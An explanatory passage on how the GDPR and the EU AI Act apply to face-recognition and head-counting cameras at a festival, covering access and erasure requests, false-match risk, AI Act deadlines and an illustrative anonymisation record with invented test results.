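People can ask an operator for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. Staff can find a loyalty-card customer by name, but not a visitor whose embedding is stored only under a record number. That visitor usually has to provide a new picture of their face, which the software converts into an embedding and compares with the stored ones.

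Under Article 11, an operator whose purpose doesn't require it to identify people need not keep or obtain extra information, such as names, just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it is unable to identify the person making a request, it must tell them so where possible, and the rights in Articles 15 to 20, which include access and erasure, do not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Under Recital 57, the operator should not refuse such information.

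A photograph, together with the time and place of a visit, will often be enough for an operator to find a person's data. An operator whose cameras recognise the same face every Saturday will struggle to show that it can't find that face on request. An operator can argue this much more convincingly if it has destroyed the only key, or if it keeps only head counts and so has nothing to search.

The search can also wrongly match the visitor to sightings of strangers. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, searching all 300,000 of the festival's sightings from one day would return about three false matches. If the visitor says which camera they passed and in which quarter of an hour, only about 78 sightings remain to be searched, and the expected number of false matches falls to about 0.0008. The operator should ask for those details before it discloses anyone's movements.

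An abusive former partner could also email someone else's photograph to learn where that person had been. A live picture taken at a service desk is safer than an emailed file. Erasure is less dangerous than access, because a wrong match leads the operator to delete a record rather than reveal it. The operator could therefore offer a camera at the exit where visitors can have their templates deleted without giving a name. It should obtain explicit consent for that search and delete the new picture straight afterwards.

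### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act applies alongside the GDPR. The AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, changed several of the Act's dates. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus proposal to amend the GDPR.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the Act's prohibitions, including those on certain biometric systems |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general rules, including the duty to tell people about biometric categorisation |
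| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the biometric systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market |

The Omnibus left the AI Act's general application date of August 2026 unchanged (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), so operators who have heard only that the Act is "delayed" may miss duties that already apply.

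**Remote biometric identification** means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The Act prohibits police from doing this in real time in public places, with narrow exceptions. The prohibition doesn't cover a private festival's watchlist, but the watchlist will fall under the high-risk rules, which don't cover one-to-one verification.

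Recognising an unnamed returning visitor is less clearly identification under the AI Act, which defines biometric identification as "establishing the identity" of a person. An operator could again argue that "same visitor as Monday" is not an identity. The EDPB's reading of the GDPR doesn't settle that question, so a cautious operator would plan for the high-risk rules.

From December 2027, an organisation using a high-risk system will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. For remote identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. At the festival, two people would have to check each of the roughly 30 false alerts a day, as well as any real ones. The logs must include the input data that led to a match, but the organiser doesn't have to keep the faces of people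 who weren't matched. Public bodies, and private companies providing public services, will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

**Biometric categorisation** means assigning people to groups on the basis of their biometric data. The Act prohibits using it to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. Other systems are high-risk if they categorise people by "sensitive or protected" attributes. It is debatable whether that includes a screen that estimates age and gender. Discrimination law protects age and gender, but Recital 54 refers to the characteristics in Article 9(1) of the GDPR, which does not mention them. Since August 2026, the shop has had to tell people about the categorisation whether or not the system is high-risk, unless the function is a strictly necessary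 part of another commercial service.

Under the transition rules, a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, apart from the 2030 deadline for public authorities. Recital 39 of the Omnibus extends this exemption to the whole model if one unit was on the market before the cutoff. A vendor that lawfully sells a single watchlist camera in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years. Its customers would still need an exception under Article 9(2) of the GDPR.

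### A record that supports an anonymity claim

The EDPB expects operators to document how they anonymised data and tested the result, and to keep that documentation after anonymisation. A vendor's certificate can't replace this documentation, because the vendor doesn't know who will receive the operator's reports or what those people already know.

The operator should begin the record with a list of the data at each stage, then name the people for whom the result is supposed to be anonymous. The EDPB mentions rogue employees, friends and neighbours, journalists, police and criminals, but does not require every operator to consider all of them. For each relevant group, the operator should record what those people could obtain and which tests the operator ran. The EDPB also recommends a safety margin, because people's capabilities change.

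Under the draft, regular reassessment is good practice but not a fixed duty, and operators that assessed a dataset under the 2014 opinion do not have to start again. But because anonymous data can become personal again, the record should list the events that would trigger a new assessment. The operator should also date the record to avoid the problem faced by Milan's transport agency, which could not prove that it had written its risk assessment in time.

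This is how the festival might complete a record for its head counter. The test results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Head counter, version 4.2, on 40 cameras; record signed on 3 May 2027 |
| Purpose and basis | Planning staff numbers and exits; legitimate interests |
| Data | Video frames and head positions, in device memory for at most 0.1 seconds; hourly averages of people in view for five groups of cameras, rounded to the nearest ten. No tracks or embeddings |
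| Perspectives considered | Organiser, vendor, stewards, police with a legal request, readers of the published report, and friends who know when someone arrived |
| Storage test | An engineer copied the devices' storage and the vendor's server after a trial day and found no frames, tracks or embeddings |
| Presence test | A tester with the published figures guessed whether a volunteer had been there, and was right in 52 of 100 attempts |
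| Vendor access | Fault logs without images; no remote view; updates only with the organiser's approval |
| Sign | "Cameras film you here to count people. We delete each image within a tenth of a second and keep only hourly averages." |
| Conclusion | Frames and head positions are personal data until deletion; the published averages are anonymous for everyone listed |
| Reassess | Every year, and after a software update, a security incident, a change of camera position or a more detailed report |

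For the presence test, a coin toss decided whether each volunteer walked past the cameras, so guessing would be right about half the time. The organiser ran the test in the quietest hours, when one person affects the figures most. The test needed a fair number of attempts because, with only 20, a method that was right 70% of the time would score 11 or fewer in about one test in nine, which is close to what guessing would score. That method would almost never score as low as 52 in 100 attempts.

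The organiser can't tell from the averages how many different people passed the camera, and may be tempted to change the system to find out. An average of 400 people in view could mean the same 400 standing near a stage for an hour or several thousand walking past. Suppose the vendor offers version 4.3, which counts "unique visitors" by computing an embedding of each face and checking whether it matches an earlier one from the same camera.

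The published figures might still be anonymous, but the update would make the record's entry about embeddings false, and the sign would not mention face matching. On the EDPB's reading, the system would be processing special-category data from the first visitor. The organiser would have to leave the function off until it had a new impact assessment and an Article 9(2) exception, which in practice would mean asking 60,000 people for explicit consent.
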